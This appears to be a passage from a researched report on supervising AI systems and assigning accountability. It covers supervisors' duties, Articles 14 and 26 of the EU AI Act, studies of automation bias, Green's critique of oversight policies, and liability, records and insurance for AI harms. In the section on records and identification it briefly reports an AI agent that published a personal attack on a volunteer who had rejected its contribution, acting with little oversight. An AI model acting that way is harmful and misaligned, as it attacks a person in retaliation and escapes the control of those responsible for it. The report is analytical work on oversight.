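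If the deployer won't provide these things, the supervisor should decline the role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who ought to check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he may need to do. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. If he checked properly and the engineers had made a mistake, they may be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers should make such checks reasonably easy.

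Unica is in a similar position if she learns that she will have one minute per file and no power to overrule a score. By accepting, she would falsely reassure applicants that somebody was checking, and she might become a moral crumple zone. She would also have good reason to refuse if the job involved reading colleagues' private messages. But refusing could cost her the job, and the university might appoint someone less scrupulous. If she can't afford to refuse, she can at least tell her manager in writing which checks she can't make.

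A supervisor who discovers misuse should report it to someone who can investigate and isn't involved. Unica may be wrong about her colleague, who could be downloading lists for a legitimate study of why applicants fail, so she should report what she saw without adding her suspicions, and pass on only the relevant records. Staff should also know in advance what a supervisor can see, or they may avoid using the program for sensitive but legitimate work. Reporting faults in the program raises fewer privacy problems and lets the supplier fix the faults for other universities too.

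Finally, applicants should be able to contest a decision, ideally before someone other than Unica. Appeals can catch mistakes that her sample misses. If 10% of the 3,000 rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the university will need 150 hours, more than twice as long as the checks. That is a lot of time, but a wrong rejection can change the course of someone's career. The university can explain its reasons without revealing anything about Unica's other work. Appeals don't replace the other checks, because Alexa would see only her own result and couldn't know that a nearly identical applicant would have passed.

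### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Deployers have separate duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. The two articles cover some of the norms above much better than others:

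| Norm | Closest duty in Articles 14 and 26 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use the tool | Use the maker's information in any data protection assessment the law requires | A general duty to consider doing without the tool |
| Match checking to stakes | Make oversight measures appropriate and proportionate | How much checking is enough |
| Provide time, training and authority | Choose supervisors with competence, training, authority and support | Any mention of time, though "support" could include it |
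| Decline an unworkable role | None | The whole norm |
| Report misuse | Report serious incidents; report risks that arise when people follow the instructions, and suspend use | Misuse that breaks the instructions but causes no serious incident |
| Let people contest results | Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | A way to challenge the decision |

Sterz and colleagues analysed a version of Article 14 from shortly before its final adoption and criticised it for mixing very specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones. The article names automation bias but not exhaustion or poor motivation, and it requires supervisors to understand outputs without mentioning inputs. Leaving out inputs could matter in a case like Alexa's, where Unica discovered the problem by looking at an input, the applicant's university. The Act contains little that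 corresponds directly to fitting intentions, although its penalties give companies a reason to behave well.

Neither article limits how closely a supervisor may watch the people who use a system. Employers must tell workers before making them subject to a high-risk system at work, but this duty doesn't restrict monitoring. Users have to rely mainly on data protection and employment law to limit how they are monitored.

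These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the regulation that banned AI-generated intimate images also postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to National Law Review include AI used in education. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A university that uses a program to score applicants before the duties start still has the same moral reasons to supervise it properly.

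Both articles place their duties on organisations, not on the individual supervisor. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised how little the draft covered supervisors' own responsibilities. If Unica knowingly accepts a job she can't do, her university may therefore be in breach of Article 26, but she is not.

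## How well people catch errors in AI outputs

Even a supervisor with enough time, training and authority will miss some errors in an AI system's outputs, and she may replace some correct outputs with wrong ones. How often she does each determines whether her work protects anybody. These rates also affect who is to blame, because a deployer that knows its supervisors will miss many errors can't treat every miss as a supervisor's fault.

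### Automation bias and wrongful overruling

*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (Cañas, 2022) describes two kinds of mistake that people make through automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. For example, a clerk may refuse a claim because a program has misread the policy, even though she has the policy in front of her. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. If the program fails to flag a forged receipt, for instance, the clerk may pay the claim without looking at the receipt.

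People may change their minds after seeing an AI output because of bias or for good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists said they sometimes changed their rating of a breast scan because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement.

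The opposite mistake is to reject a correct output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't had 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access gained little from the model, either because they rejected its correct answers or because they didn't ask it the right questions.

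### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a program sorts 300 insurance claims a day into those to pay and those to refuse, and 4% of its answers, or 12, are wrong. A supervisor reviews them all. She corrects 60% of the wrong answers, which leaves 4.8 a day on average, but she also wrongly overrules 5% of the 288 correct ones:

errors after review = (40% × 12) + (5% × 288) = 4.8 + 14.4 = 19.2

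Her review has raised the number of errors from 12 to 19.2. She removes 7.2 errors a day, so her review reduces the total only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 7.2 of the 288 correct answers, or 2.5%. Even catching all 12 errors wouldn't be enough, because wrongly overruling 5% of the correct answers would still leave 14.4 errors.

The same supervisor would be useful with a worse program. If 20% of the answers were wrong, she would correct 36 of the 60 errors and introduce 12 new ones, leaving 36 errors instead of 60. If the maker then improves the program, she can start to add more errors than she removes, even though she works the same way.

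This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but refusing to pay a family whose house has flooded may do far more damage than paying a claim the policy excludes. In the first example she introduces twice as many errors as she removes, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are, on average, more than twice as harmful as those she introduces.

### Experiments with doctors

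Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an influential experiment on automation bias in medicine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

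These figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to the right suggestions helping. The product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which would be a high error rate for a real product. The experiment is better evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced doctors than of how often this happens in hospitals.

Later studies have found smaller effects among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers in each group, one unusually cautious or trusting person could have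 greatly affected the result.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct initial judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%. They switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice 29 times, so they lost slightly more correct judgements than they gained. The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed wrong advice at a higher rate when they received it.

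Doctors trained in AI can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's answers. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the drop on those cases was about twice as large.

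The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it. But it does show that a deployer can't assume such a course will solve the problem.

### Easy and difficult errors

How well people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise,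 even though those rules were on the screen. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others, including fewer correct ones. The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference.

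People who were sceptical about AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also tended to reject more correct figures. Suspicion helped because more than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so the finding doesn't mean that a deployer should simply appoint sceptics. The insurance program is right 96% of the time, and a supervisor who is just as suspicious of it could easily do more harm than good.

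### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

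| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can recognise most birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who spots fake reviews barely better than chance has little basis for overruling the AI.

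Most of those experiments predated today's text generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small, so the analysis may contain undetected mistakes.

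These results cast doubt on the idea that adding a human reviewer always makes a good system safer. However, the experiments measured performance at a task, and most did not involve deliberate misuse. A supervisor who is worse than a program at scoring applicants may be much better at noticing that a colleague is selling the applicants' names.

### Responsibility without a choice

A deployer could reduce mistakes by preventing supervisors from choosing unsafe options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects supervisors' sense of responsibility. They asked people to judge themselves, unlike the experiments on how observers assign blame. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone getting into difficulty, for example in bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed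 six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

In the last round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

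The paper reports H, a statistic for comparing ranked answers across groups, but no separate effect sizes. H was 98.87 for responsibility, 58.58 for causing the crash and 18.56 for knowledge. Dividing each by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives a rough effect size. By this measure, the number of available actions had a large effect on felt responsibility, accounting for about 36% of the variation, compared with 21% for causing the crash and 7% for knowledge.

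Participants with six options felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, even though no action could have prevented it. This suggests that giving supervisors many useless options could lead them to accept blame they don't deserve. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which resemble the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe.

In the first nine rounds, participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available. Participants did no better with two options than with six.

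The study has clear limits. Nothing real was at stake, and the participants were not trained drone supervisors. It measured only how responsible people felt and did not ask about the deployer. A real AI system would also sometimes grey out the right action, leaving the supervisor unable to prevent the harm.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

A law that requires a human supervisor may make people think a system is safe even if the supervisor adds nothing to safety. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on how people should oversee the software that governments use. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people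 are bad at judging when to follow an algorithm and when to overrule it.

Green cites research in which police in London greatly overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more people in jail. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, supervisors are expected to stay aware of automation bias, but Green cites evidence that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

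Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, which estimate the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people, provided the judges used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the scores are not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use them. If they are supposed to improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences, and the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness remain.

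Oversight rules can also shift blame towards junior staff, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. When police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

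He proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Developers could first run cheap experiments with members of the public and then test the staff who would use the system. The agency would then publish this justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. After adoption, staff would record how people used the algorithm, including when they overruled it.

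Green would ban some systems even if people could supervise them perfectly. He thinks, for example, that police facial recognition would be unjust even if it were accurate, and that better oversight would only make it harder to oppose.

### The case for relying on people

People do sometimes catch an AI's errors. Green himself mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result, such as people judging whether a stranger would reoffend. However, the trial in Pakistan found a large effect among doctors making diagnoses, so expertise and a familiar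 task don't guarantee that people will catch errors.

Whether a person can check the answer seems to matter as much. Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up the way a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to verify, which fits the difference between the easy and difficult errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Green's pessimism is therefore more convincing for risk scores than for drafts and summaries that somebody can compare with a source, although the lawyers who filed invented cases show that people may not check.

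A defender of oversight could also object to Green's standard of proof. People with AI usually outperform people alone, so a government that waits for proof that oversight works may keep using a worse process. This objection is fair if the existing process is poor and the algorithm's mistakes are easy to reverse. It is weaker for sentencing or child protection, where a mistake can do lasting damage and experiments beforehand would be a small burden by comparison. Green doesn't propose his full procedure for uses like drafting office letters, where it would be excessive.

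### What helps supervisors

One promising measure is to have the supervisor make her own decision before she sees the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces excessive reliance on AI. But she then has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the saving that led the deployer to buy the program. A deployer could reserve this method for decisions with serious consequences.

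According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task unaided. A clerk can check a policy summary in seconds if it links to the exact clause, whereas a fluent paragraph of reasons may only make a wrong answer sound more convincing. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but they caution that comparisons across studies don't establish what caused the difference.

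A warning about particular outputs can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. However, people may stop checking answers with a green light, and a wrong answer can get one if the other models make the same mistake.

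The evidence for reducing workload is less direct. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Both findings are reasons for a deployer not to rush its supervisors, but neither shows how many outputs one person can safely check in a day.

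Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that practice with a system's mistakes may help. But encountering errors isn't always enough. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, whether participants began with three wrong figures or three correct ones made no clear difference to how well they checked the rest. Supervisors might learn more if someone told them which errors they had missed.

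Planted errors also let a deployer measure how well its supervisors work, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. The insurer could add invented claims with known errors to the supervisor's queue and remove them before anyone acts on them. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The insurer would also need to know how often she overrules correct answers. In the first example she changes about 22 answers a day, so a colleague could recheck those instead of all 300 and reverse the changes that were mistakes.

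## Records, explanation, sanctions and compensation

Even good supervisors miss some errors, so people harmed by an AI system need a way to find out what happened and obtain a remedy. Suppose a letting agency in Dublin uses an AI tool to draft references for departing tenants. One tenant's file shows €1,800 beside her name, which is the deposit the agency still has to return, but the tool writes that she left owing €1,800 in rent. An employee approves the reference and sends it to a landlord who was about to offer her a flat. The landlord turns her down without giving a reason, and she spends €2,100 on three weeks of temporary accommodation before finding another home.

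The employee, the agency and the tool's maker may all be partly responsible, but that does little to help the tenant unless somebody can hold them accountable.

### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a court, an audit office, a professional association or the actor's boss.

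Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. The consequences don't have to be formal punishments, though. Ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone but can be very effective at obtaining redress. The forum may also leave the consequences to another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

Openness alone is therefore not accountability. If the agency publishes a policy on its use of AI, the tenant can read it, but nobody has to question the agency about her reference. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A maker that advertises "accountable AI" is claiming the virtue, but the tenant needs a mechanism that requires someone to question the agency.

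Bovens was writing about public bodies, which usually keep files and have officials whom a forum can summon. AI users may have neither, so somebody first has to record what happened and identify the people involved. Repair is separate from sanction, since fining the agency would not correct the reference. A complete process therefore has six stages: record, identify, explain, judge, sanction and repair.

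### Records and identification

A useful record would include the employee's instruction, the file the tool used, the tool's version, its draft, the employee's changes and who received the reference. The agency has to save these at the time, because a text generator may respond differently to the same request the next day. *Ensure accountability*, guidance for researchers from the publisher Frontiers, recommends that records of high-impact uses show which decisions a person made and which outputs came from AI.

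The agency might keep only the final letter, or delete its logs too soon. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a tenant may take longer than that to discover why landlords keep refusing her.

Even a complete log can mislead. Suppose the tool makes employees click "I have checked this draft" but never shows them the tenant's account. The click would make an employee look careless without helping him check anything. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, warns of a similar problem in medicine, where developers can design both the system's recommendations and the record on which their own future liability depends.

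The tenant can identify the agency, and the agency can identify the employee unless its staff share a login. Other victims have more trouble identifying the person responsible. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, notes that Ashley St. Clair's suit over sexualised images names Grok's maker but none of the users whose prompts produced them. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. The person responsible for the agent contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. Shambaugh received some explanation, but no forum could question the person who gave it because that person was anonymous.

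The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives sellers a reason to identify makers. A victim who can't identify a liable company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one. If the distributor names neither such a company nor its own supplier within a month, it becomes liable itself.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to classify AI systems by their risk and by whether somebody can answer for them, much as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves. A city's advice chatbot would be a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients would be a pit bull. Both have owners who must answer for the harm they cause. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified would be a fox, which people largely tolerate. That tolerance does little for people harmed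 by such a model, but the tenant wouldn't need to find its owner, because she already knows which agency used it.

### Explanation and judgement

The tenant needs to know why the tool produced a false statement and why the agency sent it. The agency's staff can explain their part without understanding neural networks. The employee can say whether he looked at her account, and his manager can say how long staff had for each reference.

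Explaining the tool's error is harder without the maker's help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers are often less technically capable than developers, and that users may not know about failures already found further up the supply chain. The maker of the reference tool may have test results showing that the tool confuses deposits with debts. If the maker keeps them secret, even an honest agency can't fully explain what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people struggle to trace harms to design choices, especially since companies' risk management isn't fully public.

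Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

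A forum also needs independence, expertise and the power to act, and few have all three. The agency's manager understands the office but has a reason to find nobody at fault. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) finds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States can test AI models but cannot order a recall. Other US agencies have such powers, but each covers only one area, such as medical devices or lending. Hilbert proposes a specialist agency that could require approval before release for some systems with serious consequences. Requiring approval would be excessive for a tool that drafts references. A data protection authority could handle the tenant's complaint, since the main question is whether a statement about her was true.

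### Sanctions and repair

Sanctions should reach the people who could have prevented the harm. If the agency dismisses the employee but still gives his replacement three minutes per reference, the next tenant won't be much safer. A fine can also be too small to matter, since an agency that saves €30,000 a year in wages by using the tool may treat €5,000 as a business expense. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence, and a letting agency that depends on landlords' trust might fear it more than the fine.

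The agency should first correct the reference. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the tenant can demand that it correct false information about her, and it must normally tell everyone who received the information about the correction. If the agency kept no list of recipients, it can't do this reliably, and another landlord may keep using the false reference. The agency should also return her deposit and cover her costs, and the maker should fix the fault and warn its other customers. The tenant still won't get the first flat if the landlord has already let it to somebody else.

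### What a harmed person must prove

A person seeking compensation can rely on several forms of liability, which differ in what they require her to prove:

| Form of liability | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, usually for negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, causing a loss the law recognises | Showing what the defendant should have done differently |
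| Employers' liability for their staff | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job | A person usually has to have been at fault |
| Product liability | The product was defective and caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Showing the defect, and the narrow range of damage |

The tenant's most natural claim against the agency is negligence. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence claims, but in the English case *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference for a former employee. The tenant could argue that the same reasoning applies to letting agencies, although an Irish court would not have to follow an English decision.

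A negligence claim against the maker is harder. Hilbert points out that a claimant may be unable to show which design choice in a model with billions of parameters produced a harmful output. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that existing law can overcome many such "black-box" obstacles, partly by judging whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable. This argument is convincing for a claim against the agency, since the tenant doesn't need to know how the model works to show that the agency skipped an obvious check. It is less convincing for a claim against the maker, because she can't judge how the model was trained and tested without evidence that only the maker has.

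Employers' liability lets the tenant sue the agency instead of an employee who may have no money. It applies even if the agency chose and trained him well. But Petrin (2026) warns that rules which depend on a particular person's fault work less well as AI systems become more opaque and autonomous. If the tool gave the employee no way to see the tenant's account, he may not have been negligent, in which case she couldn't hold the agency liable for his conduct. She could still claim that the agency itself was careless in arranging the work this way, much as Air Canada was liable for failing to make its chatbot accurate.

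Economists also ask whose liability would do most to prevent errors. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from a theoretical model that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. The best rule may also change as the technology improves. There is good reason to hold the agency liable if the prospect of paying makes it check every alleged debt. If it would pay the occasional claim and change nothing, the maker might be a better choice, because it can correct the fault for every customer.

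### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending against any of these claims by saying that the AI acted on its own. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't make anybody liable, since the claimant must still prove the rest of her case. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the letting agency were in California, it could not simply blame the tool, but it could argue that the maker had concealed a known fault, and the maker could reply that the agency had ignored a warning.

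The maker could even argue that nobody could have foreseen this error, which comes close to the defence that AB 316 bars. But to assess foreseeability, a court has to examine what the maker knew, including its test results. If the maker could win by saying that the AI acted autonomously, the court might never examine that evidence.

### The EU directives and the US AI LEAD Act

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, so both regimes will apply for a time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. EU countries must write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts.

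The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the connection is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

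The maker of a defective tool doesn't owe the victim less because a third party, such as the agency's careless employee, also contributed to the damage, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from others afterwards. It also can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

Despite these advantages, the directive probably wouldn't help the tenant. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not damage to her reputation or financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents sold to consumers and notes that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its agent with the client. If losing the flat had caused the tenant a medically recognised psychological illness, she might have a claim for the illness and the resulting costs. She would still have to show that the tool lacked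 the safety people can expect, a test that courts have mostly applied to dangerous objects rather than false statements.

The EU had planned other rules for claims like hers. The proposed AI Liability Directive dealt with disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Fault-based claims therefore still depend mainly on national law.

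*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the idea. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties and penalties, and gives the tenant no right to recover her €2,100.

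The GDPR is more useful to the tenant. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and entitles people to compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules. An organisation that breaks them escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the loss. This weakens the argument that the tenant needs a new law to claim against the agency. A claim against the maker is less certain, because the agency decided how to use her data.

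In the United States, senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it was still a bill when Stone described it in February 2026. It would let people sue AI developers for defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product, and would make deployers liable if they misuse an AI system and harm somebody. Individuals, groups of victims, and federal or state attorneys general could sue in federal court. A tenant could sue both the developer and the deployer under this law without depending on her state's rules.

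### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. Governments could require companies that use AI in decisions about people to carry insurance, as drivers must in many countries. The revised Product Liability Directive already allows EU countries to use or set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

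Insurance can also make companies less careful. Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 references a year and, without checks, two of them contain false statements that each cost a tenant €3,000, for an expected harm of €6,000. Two minutes of checking per reference would prevent 80% of this harm, or €4,800, and cost about €667 in wages at €20 an hour. If every agency pays the same premium, one that skips the checks saves €667 while the insurer pays for the extra harm. An insurer could restore the incentive to check by charging less to agencies that do, but it would need good records to identify them.

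One faulty update could also put false debts into references at thousands of agencies in the same week, whereas individual employees make mistakes at different times. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sees a related problem with AI that gives financial advice, since a falling market hits all its customers at once. He regards this market risk as uninsurable and argues that developers should not have to cover the losses unless they are at fault. False references are more suitable for insurance, because a maker can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few customers first.

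Hilbert suggests several American models for sharing the cost when causes are hard to separate. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool, and a tax on each vaccine dose funds compensation for injuries. About 60% of awards from the vaccine fund come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert presents such funds as a complement to fault-based claims.

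### Paying without being at fault

The main moral objection to liability without fault, also called strict liability, is that it separates payment from blame. A careful agency and a reckless one might pay the same amount for the same false reference, so the tenant couldn't tell from the payment whether anybody had wronged her. The reckless agency could also come to regard compensation as a cost of doing business. *Just Strict Liability* criticises the common habit of justifying strict liability purely as a policy instrument, which would let officials spare whichever industries they favour. The article instead defends it as a matter of justice between the person who creates a danger and the person it injures.

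This is a better reason to compensate the tenant than efficiency alone. The agency gained from a risky way of writing references and she suffered the loss, so it may owe her compensation even if it took reasonable care. But accepting this argument doesn't answer her question about what went wrong.

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) separates liability from the duty of care and the obligation to justify one's conduct. Compensation satisfies only the liability. An insurer could pay the tenant within weeks, before a regulator or court established who was at fault, but the payment risks ending the inquiry. Insurance policies often forbid a customer to admit fault, and settlements often require the victim to keep quiet. A compulsory scheme should therefore allow the agency to explain and apologise without losing its cover.

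### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers a way to find everyone who may have to answer for an AI output. In his paper, published in the journal PNAS in October 2026, he begins with the objective function, the formula that measures success during machine learning. A person has to choose it before the system can learn anything. This is true even of "unsupervised" learning, in which nobody labels the examples. Other people's decisions then shape what the system does, and Hilbert arranges them in five layers:

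- **Objective:** investors and developers decide what the system should optimise.
- **Training:** the developer selects the data and adjusts the system's behaviour.
- **Deployment:** a provider or deployer chooses the setting, the audience and the safeguards.
- **User instructions:** the user tells the system what to do.
- **Continuing care:** users and operators watch for harm and respond to it.

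At each layer, Hilbert considers whether the conduct was intentional and how specific the intention was (attribution), whether the conduct foreseeably caused the harm (causation), and what share of the liability should follow (apportionment). He argues that the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that no longer derived from any human choice. No existing system can do this.

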